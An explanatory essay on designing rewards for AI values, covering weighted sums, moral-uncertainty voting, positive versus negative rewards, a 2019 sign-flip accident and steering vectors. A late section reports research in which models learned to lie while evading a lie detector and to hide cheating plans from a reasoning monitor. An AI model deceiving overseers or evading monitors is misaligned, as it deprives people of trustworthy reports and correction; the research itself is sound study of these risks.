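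People's choices often break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are different from their behaviour, so a bad choice doesn't show that the goal was irrational. This is a fair answer to careless mistakes, but it is less convincing when someone stands by a choice after thinking it over. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) want to keep the hypothesis but treat it more cautiously. They argue that anyone who writes a Markov reward forces a goal to fit the five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate.

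### A task that no Markov reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes simple tasks that a Markov reward can't express. One has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. For example, the robot in Ana's flat might go back and forth between the kitchen and the bedroom, and either sing or stay quiet in each. Ana wants it to sing in exactly one room and doesn't mind which.

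Let *a* be the reward for singing in the kitchen and *b* the reward for staying quiet there. Let *c* and *d* be the corresponding rewards for the bedroom.

| Routine | Total for one round | Does Ana accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sing only in the kitchen | *a* + *d* | Yes |
| Sing only in the bedroom | *b* + *c* | Yes |
| Sing in both | *a* + *c* | No |
| Sing in neither | *b* + *d* | No |

The totals for the two acceptable routines add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable routines scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger than the second. The sums are equal, so no choice of the four rewards can express what Ana wants.

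The same problem arises for a robot that may walk in any direction as long as it never turns. In both tasks, whether an act is right depends on what the agent does elsewhere. Bowling and colleagues report that later research solved the two-state example by adding information to the state. If the state includes whether the robot sang in the last room, an ordinary reward is enough. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward for a task or determines that none exists. It works in small, fully known environments, and Ana's flat is neither small in this sense nor fully known.

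Another of their examples is harder to fix. Two policies may differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. They produce the same histories and earn the same total, so no reward can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude preferences between such policies by assumption, because they judge a policy by the histories it produces. This is sensible for most tasks, but people who want to be loved often care about what would happen in other circumstances. Ana may want a companion robot that would stay if she became difficult, even if she never does. As long as she remains easy company, a robot that would stay earns the same total reward as one that would leave.

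### Values that people can't rank or trade

Completeness is the most controversial axiom for someone who cares about several values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone might prefer neither country yet not find them equally good, which the paper calls a preferential gap.

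A small improvement shows how a gap differs from a tie. If both countries had a utility of 7, an extra hundred dollars in the second would raise it to perhaps 7.01 and make it the better choice, but many people would still be unable to choose. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan quote, similarly argues that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass.

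Another way to represent such preferences is to give each option a range of utilities. If staying has a range of 5 to 8 and emigrating has a range of 4 to 9, the ranges overlap and neither option ranks higher. An option with a range of 1 to 3 ranks below both. A third way is to keep a separate number for each value. If staying scores 9 for freedom and 2 for security, and emigrating scores 2 for freedom and 9 for security, neither is at least as good as the other on both values, so neither ranks higher.

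Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. A person first judges each option by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as the situation allows, and finally chooses from a ranking that may have gaps. A robot that modelled Ana this way might learn that she puts honesty far ahead of kindness when she asks about her medicines, but has no settled view when she asks about her sister.

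Someone who has to choose between two options she can't rank may just pick one. Ana's final choice therefore may not show which option she prefers, though economists may argue that it does. A more serious objection is that an agent with gaps in its ranking can make a series of swaps that leaves it with something it knows is worse than what it had. If it can't rank A against B, it may swap A for B. If it also can't rank B against a slightly worse version of A, it may then swap B for that. An agent can avoid this by remembering what it has given up, but then its choice no longer depends only on the options it has now.

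### Weighted sums

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) disputes a stronger claim by Sutton and three co-authors, that maximizing a single reward is enough to explain all of intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward can represent a weighted sum of several objectives, but point out that maximizing a weighted sum can never select certain reasonable compromises.

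Suppose Ana asks whether her sister will ever forgive her, and the robot can give one of these replies:

- Flattering: "She'll ring tomorrow, I'm sure of it."
- Blunt: "Probably not. It's been two years."
- Careful: "I don't know. Would you like to write to her?"

The designers score each reply for kindness and for honesty, and saying nothing scores 0. The last two columns use a curve that weights losses more heavily than gains.

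| Reply | Kindness | Honesty | Sum | Curve | Curve, scores divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 6 | −2 | 4 | −4.44 | 0.25 |
| Blunt | −1 | 4 | 3 | −0.11 | 0.23 |
| Careful | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.39 | 0.19 |

Only the careful reply does no harm to either value, but no weighted sum selects it. If the weight on kindness is *w* and the weight on honesty is 1 − *w*, the careful reply beats the flattering one only if *w* is below 0.375 and beats the blunt one only if *w* is above 0.6. As *w* rises, the robot switches directly from the blunt reply to the flattering one.

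If the robot gives the flattering reply half the time and the blunt one half the time, it averages 2.5 for kindness and 1 for honesty, which is at least as good as the careful reply on both. A defender of weighted sums could argue that the robot therefore does better by alternating. But Ana would hear a comforting falsehood one day and a hard truth the next, and never a reply with the average scores.

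The example shows a problem with weighted sums, but not with using one number for each reply. If the score were the lower of the two values, the careful reply would score highest, with 1 compared to −2 and −1 for the others. Vamplew and colleagues also mention absolute priorities, where no amount of one value can make up for any loss of another. In general, no single number can represent these priorities, although a very large weight can imitate them when there are only a few possible scores.

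Vamplew and colleagues recommend that agents receive a separate reward for each objective. If Ana decides that she wants more honesty, a robot that has learned about kindness and honesty separately can adapt quickly, while one that has received only the total has to learn again. Separate rewards also make it easier to see why the robot gave a bad reply. Vamplew and colleagues compare this use of separate rewards with animals, which value food more when they are hungry and water more when they are thirsty, so the relative value of the two keeps changing.

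Bowling and colleagues accept that separate rewards can express more goals than a single reward, but note that the extra goals violate at least one of the axioms. A robot with separate rewards must also still choose a reply. If it uses a weighted sum of the rewards, its designers have to decide the weights and the units.

### Hard limits on harm

The designers could have the robot reject any reply that scores below a set limit on kindness or honesty, then pick the remaining reply with the highest sum. If the limit is −2, the robot flatters. At −1, the flattering reply is ruled out and the robot is blunt, and at 0 it gives the careful reply. The designers no longer have to decide how much of one value makes up for a serious harm to the other, but they do have to decide how low a score counts as serious harm.

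Designers must also decide whether the limit applies to each reply or to the average. Many constrained methods in reinforcement learning limit an expected total. Suppose the robot must be as kind as possible while its average honesty stays at 0 or above. It prefers the careful reply to the flattering one because flattery breaks the limit. But suppose it will be blunt on half the days anyway. Being careful on the other days gives an average of 0 for kindness and 2.5 for honesty, while flattering on those days gives 2.5 for kindness and 1 for honesty. The robot now prefers to flatter, because flattery is kinder and the blunt days keep average honesty above the limit.

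Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can violate the independence axiom, because mixing both options with the same third option reverses the preference between them. They conclude that such goals fall outside their version of the reward hypothesis. One could equally conclude that the axiom is too strict, but here the reversal looks like a flaw in the constraint.

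A limit on each act avoids the offsetting but is hard to apply to risk. Each time the robot crosses the kitchen, it has a tiny chance of knocking Ana over. The robot can't move if the limit allows no chance of injury, but if the designers allow a chance of one in a million, they have again put a number on her safety.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, propose a design in which a filter first removes acts that break non-negotiable rules. A second component then chooses, depending on the situation, between a policy trained for good character and one trained for good outcomes. They haven't tested this framework. They also ask whether any such agent can ultimately avoid reducing its ethical guidance to a single reward, and suggest that if it can't, the fault may lie in standard reinforcement learning.

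### Curves that count losses more than gains

A curve can discourage harm without a sharp limit. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, apply a curve to each score before adding. The one that did best in their experiments is

- ln(*x* + 1) if the score *x* is above 0
- 1 − *e*^(−*x*) if it is 0 or below

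A score of 6 becomes 1.95, while a score of −2 becomes −6.39. The flattering reply therefore gets 1.95 − 6.39 = −4.44, and the careful reply scores higher.

With the curve, the choice of unit can change which reply wins. Dividing every score by 10 would not change the winner in a plain sum, but with the curve it makes the flattering reply win again, as the last column of the table shows. This happens because the curve is almost a straight line near zero, so small scores behave much as they do in a plain sum.

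Where the scale puts zero now matters too. If the designers add 2 to every kindness score, the blunt reply gets 2.30 and the careful one 2.08, so the robot chooses the blunt reply. Smith and colleagues set zero at the value of taking no action. This is sensible for a robot that can stay quiet, but when Ana has asked a direct question, silence may itself be unkind.

Smith and colleagues trained simple agents on small grids, with one score for doing the task and another for avoiding damage. In one task, an agent delivered bottles that broke if dropped. In another, it had to push a box out of its way without getting the box stuck in a corner. They compared the curve with a plain sum and a threshold method, which first brings the damage-avoidance score up to a set level and then maximizes the task score. They also multiplied the damage-avoidance score by different amounts. The table gives average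 results during training on a measure that combines both aims, where higher is better.

| Task | Damage score | Plain sum | Threshold | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles | Original | 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Bottles | Multiplied by 100 | 6.1 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Box | Original | −15.0 | 10.8 | −10.3 |
| Box | Multiplied by 10 | −15.0 | 10.7 | 10.9 |

No method was best throughout. With the original scores, the curve did best with the bottles but badly with the box. Multiplying the damage score by 10 made the curve as good as the threshold with the box. The comparison favored the threshold, because its designers had tuned it for the original scores. After training, the best curve and the threshold did about equally well, so the curve's main benefit was that the agent made fewer mistakes while it learned. A robot that learns in Ana's kitchen would need that benefit, but its designers would have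 to find the right unit for the damage score before the robot broke anything.

### Voting between moral theories

The designers may also disagree about what makes an act right. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each moral theory a credence, the probability that it is correct. They illustrate this with a runaway trolley that is heading for a group of people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley towards two other people, or push a large man into its path, which harms only him. A utilitarian theory counts everyone who comes to harm. A deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, counts only harm that the agent causes, and counts pushing as worse than diverting. If there are ten people in the group, the scores are:

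| Theory | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

The simplest method multiplies each theory's scores by the agent's credence in that theory and adds the results for each action. With a credence of 0.5 in each theory, pushing gets −2.5, diverting −1.5 and doing nothing −5, so the agent diverts the trolley. But nothing fixes the units of one theory relative to the other. Multiplying the deontological scores by 100 doesn't change the theory, but the agent now does nothing. Combining kindness and honesty raises the same problem, but an exchange rate between moral theories is harder to agree on.

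Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on its units. In their first method, Nash voting, they trained a separate agent for each theory to vote for or against the available acts. Each agent has the same budget of votes, and its votes are multiplied by its theory's credence. In the trolley problem, each agent used its whole budget on its theory's preferred act, so the act preferred by the theory with the higher credence always won. The voting never resulted in diverting the trolley, although this is the obvious compromise. In a simpler version with only two options, the number of people in danger made no difference. It began to matter when the agents faced two such decisions in a row with one budget, because they could then save votes for a more important decision.

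Their second method, variance voting, prevents tactical voting. It subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores, divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, and multiplies by the credence. If we apply this to the table with equal credences, diverting gets 0.49, doing nothing −0.21 and pushing −0.27. Multiplying one theory's scores by 100 no longer changes the result. In the full method, the spread is averaged over all the situations the agent meets, so a theory has more influence in situations where its scores differ more than usual.

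However, the result can depend on an option that scores badly under every theory. Suppose the agent can only divert the trolley, which harms one person, or do nothing, which harms five. Diverting scores −1 under both theories, while doing nothing scores −5 under the utilitarian theory and 0 under the deontological one. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in the utilitarian theory diverts the trolley. Now add a button that would harm 300 people, with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10. This option scores worst under both theories, but it stretches the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between harming one person and harming five almost disappears. The agent then does nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in trained agents. Nash voting was unaffected by the extra option, but Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that a voting rule that involves no chance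 and isn't a dictatorship can't both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options.

Voting therefore replaces the exchange rate with other numerical choices. The designers must set the credences, choose which options to list and, for variance voting, choose which situations count towards the spread. Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest a way to return to a common scale, by asking people what the agent should do in particular dilemmas and inferring the exchange rate from their answers. Ana's robot would have to ask her how much kindness she would give up for a more honest answer about her sister, which she may not know.

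## What positive and negative rewards do in training

After the designers combine scores for kindness, honesty and other qualities into one reward, a training algorithm uses that number to change the language model. The change depends on how the reward compares with other rewards and on what the model already tends to say, so a negative reward for hate and a positive reward for love affect the model differently.

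### From a reward to a change in probability

A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit. It raises *e* to each logit and divides each result by the total to get probabilities. Adding 0.5 to one logit therefore multiplies that token's odds against any other token by *e*^0.5, or about 1.6.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the network to change these logits. The model generates a reply, the reply gets a reward, and the algorithm makes the reply more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. The baseline is often the average reward of several attempts at the same prompt.

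Suppose the robot's model makes four attempts at answering Ana and gets rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting the average reward, 0.75, gives an advantage of +0.25 for each 1 and −0.75 for the 0. The 0 therefore works as a punishment, even though no reward was negative, and its effect is three times as strong as that of each 1. If the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, each 0 has an advantage of only −0.25. If all four attempts get 1, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from its four kind answers.

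Whether a reward counts as positive or negative therefore depends on the group average, which *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as the boundary where the update changes direction. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) points out that rewards keep their original sign if correct answers always get +1 and wrong ones −1, because the average can't lie outside that range. With a reward model's scores, the same reply can count as positive in a group of weak replies and negative in a group of strong ones.

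One popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) describes. For rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages become +0.5 and −1.5. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.99 give the same advantages, and so do 1, 1, 1 and −100. If the designers score a reply with a missing comma at 0.99 and a cruel reply at −100, training discourages both equally when each appears with three perfect replies. The difference in score matters only when both faults appear in the same group. The reply with the missing comma then gets an advantage of about +0.5, so training reinforces it.

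The algorithm usually reuses each batch of attempts for several updates, but limits how far they can move a token's probability. Zhu and colleagues set this limit at 20%. The algorithm stops raising a rewarded token once its probability is 20% above its value when the model generated the reply, and stops lowering a punished token once it is 20% below. Even with a large advantage, a rewarded token with a probability of 0.01 rises only to about 0.012 in one batch, and one with 0.5 rises to about 0.6.

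### Why punishment is not reward in reverse

Punishing a model for hateful answers doesn't show it what to answer instead, so it mostly gives whichever other answers it already favoured. Suppose that when Ana mentions her sister, an early version of the model answers hatefully 50% of the time, indifferently 40% and lovingly 10%. If training removes the hateful answers and keeps the ratio between the other two the same, the model will answer indifferently 80% of the time and lovingly 20%.

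Punishing a hateful answer in policy-gradient training raises the loving answers even less. When training punishes an answer whose probability is *p*, that answer's logit falls in proportion to 1 − *p*. Zhu and colleagues show that the logit of every other answer rises in proportion to its current probability. If we treat the three kinds of answer as three options, a step that lowers the hateful logit by 0.5 raises the indifferent one by 0.4 and the loving one by only 0.1. Rewarding an answer raises its logit and lowers the others. A step of the same size that rewards a loving answer raises the loving logit by 0.9 and lowers the hateful and indifferent ones by 0.5 and 0.4.

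| | Hateful | Indifferent | Loving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Hateful answers removed, others in proportion | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| After one punishment of a hateful answer | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| After one reward for a loving answer | 37% | 33% | 30% |

Rewarding a loving answer promotes love far more than punishing a hateful one does, but the model has to produce a loving answer before it can be rewarded. When 10% of answers are loving, about two thirds of groups of four attempts contain no loving answer, while 94% contain at least one hateful answer to punish.

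If the designers keep punishing hateful answers in many small steps, the indifferent answers keep gaining faster than the loving ones. By the time hateful answers have fallen to 1%, indifferent answers make up about 96% and loving ones about 3%, which is less than at the start. A KL penalty would counter this drift, since the best policy under it keeps the original four-to-one ratio of indifferent to loving answers. The calculation is a simplification, because in a real network a change to one answer also affects similar answers.

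### Learning only from right answers or only from wrong ones

Zhu and colleagues studied the effects of positive and negative rewards separately. They had two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, attempt each of 7,500 mathematics problems eight times per round. Correct answers received +1 and wrong answers −1. One version of each model learned only from its correct answers, another only from its wrong answers, and others from both.

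The table gives the percentage of problems on two tests, MATH and the harder AIME 2025, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
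| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model that was penalized for wrong answers but never rewarded for right ones improved almost as much on a single attempt as the models trained with both. The model rewarded only for correct answers became more accurate on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts at each MATH problem, it solved fewer than it had before training. Rewarding one correct solution lowers the logits of all the alternatives, including other correct solutions, so the model's answers become less varied. The AIME results for many attempts are weaker evidence because that test has only 30 problems, and the gap between 43.3% and 53.3% amounts to three problems.

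Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in the mode where it answers without first reasoning at length. Learning from wrong answers raised its single-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it gets when it reasons at length. Learning from correct answers alone did not improve the score.

Punishment pushes least on the tokens a model is most sure of, which limits the damage to its command of language. Every token in a bad reply gets the same advantage, so if the robot says, "Good riddance. She sounds horrible," training punishes "She" along with "horrible". But the push on each token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 0.99 gets a fiftieth of the push that a token with a probability of 0.5 gets. Punishment also stops by itself once the model no longer makes the mistake.

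Mathematics suits training that penalizes wrong answers unusually well, because a math answer that isn't wrong is right, whereas an answer to Ana that isn't hateful may still be indifferent. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63% of the MATH problems on one attempt, so probability taken from wrong answers could move to right ones.

### How later studies changed the picture

Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined when they trained on wrong answers alone for hundreds of updates. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found more serious problems in tests on three models. Training a mathematical Qwen model on only right answers or only wrong answers helped, but less than training it on both. Either method alone made reasoning worse in a model that had learned to reason from examples written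 by DeepSeek's R1.

The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed differently under each method. When it learned only from correct answers, it began guessing instead of working through the problem, since a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful solution. It eventually produced garbled characters when it learned only from wrong answers. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated punishment moves probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones become common.

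They also multiplied the positive and negative advantages by different factors. Doubling the positive advantages had about the same effect as halving the negative ones, so the ratio between the two factors mattered more than their absolute size. The best ratio gave positive advantages half the weight of negative ones.

Zeng and colleagues studied open-ended medical questions, which are closer to conversation because they have no single correct answer. They counted a reply as positive if its reward was at least the average for its group, and negative if it was below. On one of two test sets, an AI judge gave a quality score of 0.78 to a model trained only to imitate positive replies, 0.54 to one trained only to avoid negative replies, and 0.65 to one trained to do both. The model that only imitated positive replies scored lowest on relevance to the reference answer, with 0.69 compared with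 0.79 for the second model and 0.78 for the third.

The best ratio in this study gave below-average replies five times the weight of above-average ones. However, the main comparison of ratios used relevance and shared wording. It left out the judge's scores, on which learning from below-average replies alone had done worst. These results give developers some reason to weight negative examples more heavily, but not a ratio they can use for every task.

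### The argument for prohibitions

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) generalizes from results like those of Zhu and colleagues to argue that prohibitions are structurally better than positive preferences. Whether one reply is better than another depends on who is asking, why, and many interacting qualities, so no finite set of comparisons can fully describe what makes a reply better. A model trained on comparisons may learn a simple substitute, such as agreeing with the user. A prohibition either applies or doesn't, and people can check it without weighing everything else. Each new prohibition removes some replies and never brings any back. Cheng concludes that, with enough prohibitions, almost any remaining reply will be acceptable.

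Prohibitions can only shrink the set of permitted replies, and the replies that remain may still be poor. If Ana says she misses her sister, the reply "It's raining" breaks no rule against insults, lies or dangerous advice. The designers could prohibit replies that ignore her grief, but recognizing them takes the same understanding of context as recognizing replies that comfort her. Prohibitions can also conflict, although Cheng assumes they don't. If the truth about her sister would hurt Ana, rules against lying and against hurting her could exclude every direct answer.

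Cheng's best examples are factual, such as the rule against calling Paris the capital of Germany. Hostility is harder to check, because "You old fool" is an insult from a stranger but may be a sign of affection from Tom.

The experimental support is also weaker than it first looked. Cheng presents no new experiments, and Tang et al. show that learning only from mistakes can fail badly. Cheng predicts that models that know more about what not to say will write shorter replies, but Tang et al. and Zeng et al. both found that negative examples alone made replies longer, though they studied long chains of reasoning and medical answers, not everyday conversation.

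Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive preferences, and recommends prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. This division is more plausible. Designers could use prohibitions to rule out much of what people call hate, but they would need positive examples for most of what people call love.

### The reversed reward of 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI accidentally reversed a reward while training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Human raters saw four continuations of a passage and chose the happiest. The raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if its attitude was positive. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to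 train a reward model that worked well.

While fine-tuning GPT‑2, OpenAI researchers reorganised their code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage. The researchers were asleep while it trained, so they discovered this only afterwards. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". It suggests copying the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which workers can pull to stop the production line, so that any rater who saw something wrong could halt the training.

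A reversed reward would usually have produced gibberish. It didn't because of the KL penalty, the cost for moving away from the original model's probabilities. The reward and the penalty each have a sign, so there are four cases:

| Training maximizes | Likely result |
|---|---|
| reward − penalty | Happy, fluent text |
| −reward − penalty | Fluent text of the worst-rated kind |
| reward + penalty | Gibberish |
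| −reward + penalty | Gibberish |

With a plus sign, the penalty becomes a bonus for writing text that the original model would almost never write. GPT-2 added 24 tokens to each passage. Suppose the penalty's strength, β, is 0.1. If the original model gave each token of a fluent continuation a probability of 0.1, a model that always wrote that continuation would get a bonus of 0.1 × 24 × ln(10) ≈ 5.5. If it always wrote 24 tokens with a probability of one in a million each, the bonus would be about 33. The team had scaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so almost no difference in reward could make up for that gap of about 28.

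If the bug had put one minus sign in front of the whole objective, it would have produced the fourth case. The team reported that the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Since the model kept writing fluent text, two reversals probably cancelled out for the penalty, leaving only the reward reversed. The penalty matters even when every sign is correct. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write positive text without any penalty, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily!"

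The accident shows that reversing a sign can make a well-behaved objective harmful without making the text less fluent. The reversed model wrote what the reward model scored lowest, which was explicit text, not sad text as the ordinary opposite of "happy" would suggest. The raters' instructions had put explicit text at the bottom of the scale to keep it out, and the reversal moved it to the top. The model could already write such text, so training only had to make it more common.

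The case is weak evidence about malice. GPT-2 was writing a sentence or so at a time, and nothing suggests that it had plans or wanted to harm anyone. The case is also a single accident, and the researchers recognised the problem as soon as they saw the finished model.

### Machines that pursue the negative of human values

Some readers of OpenAI's account connected the accident to an older worry about much more powerful systems. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that a machine containing an exact description of human values, *V*, is only one error away from a machine that maximizes −*V*, which could bring about outcomes that people would consider worse than death. In a badly designed system, a cosmic ray that flipped a single bit might cause this error.

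Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy, *W*, so that the utility is *V* + *W*. *W* makes some harmless thing, such as a sheet of paper with a certain code written on it, count as the worst possible thing. If the sign flips, the machine fills the universe with such sheets rather than with suffering. Humanity would still die, but nobody would suffer a fate worse than death.

He argues that this wouldn't work for a machine that can design its own successor. The machine would notice that the paper is a danger only because *W* is part of its utility, so it would leave *W* out of the successor. The decoy could instead be something that would happen now and then anyway, with a small enough weight that the machine spends little effort on preventing it. Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early system a complete description of human values. People who label its training examples could give death and everything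 worse the same "bad" label, so that a reversed system would have no information about which outcomes are worst.

A language model in ordinary training doesn't design its successor, so the designers of Ana's robot could try a decoy by training the reward model to give its lowest score to a harmless phrase. A robot trained on the reversed reward would then repeat that phrase. But the KL penalty makes it hard to train a model to produce very rare phrases, so the phrase would need an extremely low score. A decoy is also useless if the error reverses only the part of the reward that concerns kindness.

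How much the accident supports the larger worry depends on whether a system is already capable when it is given a reversed goal. A system that learns from scratch with a reversed reward would misbehave while it was still weak, and its developers would probably notice and switch it off. They would have less time if the system was already very capable. In either case, designers can guard against this bug with little effort by scoring a few replies with an obvious ranking before training starts and checking samples while it runs.

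### Punishing lies and punishing getting caught

A reward can have the right sign and still leave open what the model should learn from it. Suppose the robot loses a point when Ana catches it in a lie. Every point it has lost is consistent with two lessons, so it might learn not to lie, or it might learn not to get caught.

Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that powerful systems will learn the second lesson. His argument covers any reward that depends only on visible behaviour and its results, which includes almost all rewards that developers use. Overseers will miss some lies, and if a missed lie cheers Ana up, the robot earns points for it. The rule "don't lie" then fits only some of the rewards, while "don't lie unless you can get away with it" fits them all.

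Designers could set traps, in which a lie seems safe but isn't. Byrnes compares this with punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. The prisoner learns that those attempts were mistakes, but he will still walk out if a riot later leaves the gate open. Designers might also hope that training will favour the simpler rule, "don't lie". Byrnes replies that learning systems handle exceptions well when the exceptions predict rewards, as when a system learns that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue.

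One critic replies that the overseers don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the system can't exploit them systematically. Byrnes answers that good oversight may prevent a system from misbehaving without removing its motivation to do so. He also concedes that his basic argument isn't conclusive, because training doesn't always find the policy with the highest reward.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a version of this problem. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an executive asks an app whether anything has gone wrong, and the deceptive answer hides that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. They trained a lie detector on the internal activity of a small Llama model, and then gave the answers these rewards:

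- an undetected lie: +2
- the truth: +1
- a detected lie: −1

If the detector catches a certain kind of lie with probability *d*, that lie earns 2 − 3*d* on average, which is more than the truth earns whenever *d* is below 1/3. If the detector catches 80% of all lies, lying at random is a bad policy because it earns −0.4 on average. But if the missed lies have something in common, a model that learns to tell only that kind of lie can earn 2 each time.

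GRPO has the model try out its own answers. In some runs, the model learned to lie in over 85% of its answers and evade the detector. In others, it became honest because the detector caught enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough. Cundy and Gleave also tried direct preference optimization, which trains on fixed pairs of answers and so gives the model less chance to discover new ways of lying. At realistic detection rates, this kept lying below 25%.

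These results show that training with an imperfect detector doesn't always teach evasion. But the models were small, and their developers had already trained them to be honest, so a strong KL penalty may have preserved that honesty. Byrnes expects that a penalty strong enough to preserve honesty in a much more capable system would also prevent it from doing anything impressive.

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes suggests studying rewards that depend on what happens inside a system as well as on what it does. He takes human pride as a model. Someone may be proud of an honest act that nobody saw, because just imagining other people's approval is rewarding. A commenter on his earlier essay objected that a system could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity too. An earlier experiment that Cundy and Gleave describe offers some evidence for this concern. Developers penalized a model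 when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, and the model's reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor. If Ana's designers punished the robot for contemptuous thoughts about her, they might get a robot that still treated her with contempt but no longer showed it in its reasoning.

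## Directions for love and hostility inside language models

Designers can also change the numbers inside a language model while it runs, without training it. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations, and passes the list through layers that each add to these numbers. The largest version of GPT-2 uses 1,600 numbers per token. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Designers multiply it by a positive or negative strength and add the result to the activations at one layer. The later layers process the altered numbers, so the model writes something different.

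This strength differs from a reward. Rewards leave a lasting change in the network, whereas the effect of steering ends when the designers stop adding the vector. The model also isn't trained to increase the strength, so setting a robot's "love" to +5 doesn't give it a reward of 5. But people tend to assume that, for both numbers, a positive value produces love, a negative one produces hate, and a larger one produces more of either.

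### Subtracting "Hate" from "Love"

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed an early steering vector from two words. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at the same layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, (3, 4) for "Love" and (−1, 4) for "Hate". The steering vector is then (4, 0). The second number cancels out because it is the same for both words. It might represent something they share, such as the capital letter. If the activations for a new prompt are (1, 5), a strength of 2 changes them to (9, 5) and a strength of −2 changes them to (−7, 5).

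Without steering, GPT-2 continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". This is a single chosen example, but Turner and colleagues also ran larger tests. In one, a model had to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Steering was the best method tested at turning negative reviews positive. Another method succeeded more often at turning positive reviews negative, but its text was much less fluent.

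Steering had a smaller effect on toxic language. On 1,000 prompts from a dataset designed to elicit it, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT, an older Meta model, and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama 3. The effect of steering also depends on the layer. At the best layer, a vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2's continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%, but it worked less well at later layers.

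### Vectors for 171 emotions

Anthropic's April 2026 study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 used far more text. For each of 171 emotion words, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories (12 on each of 100 topics) about a character who felt that emotion. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion. From each average, they subtracted the average across all the emotions, then removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text. The "loving" vector is therefore the difference between love and an average emotion, whereas the 2023 vector was the difference between love and hate.

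The researchers calculated which tokens each vector directly makes more or less likely. The "loving" vector makes "loved" and "treasure" more likely, and the tokens it suppresses most include "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly". Subtracting the vector therefore directly promotes words of doubt, and none of the five tokens this promotes most is a word of hatred.

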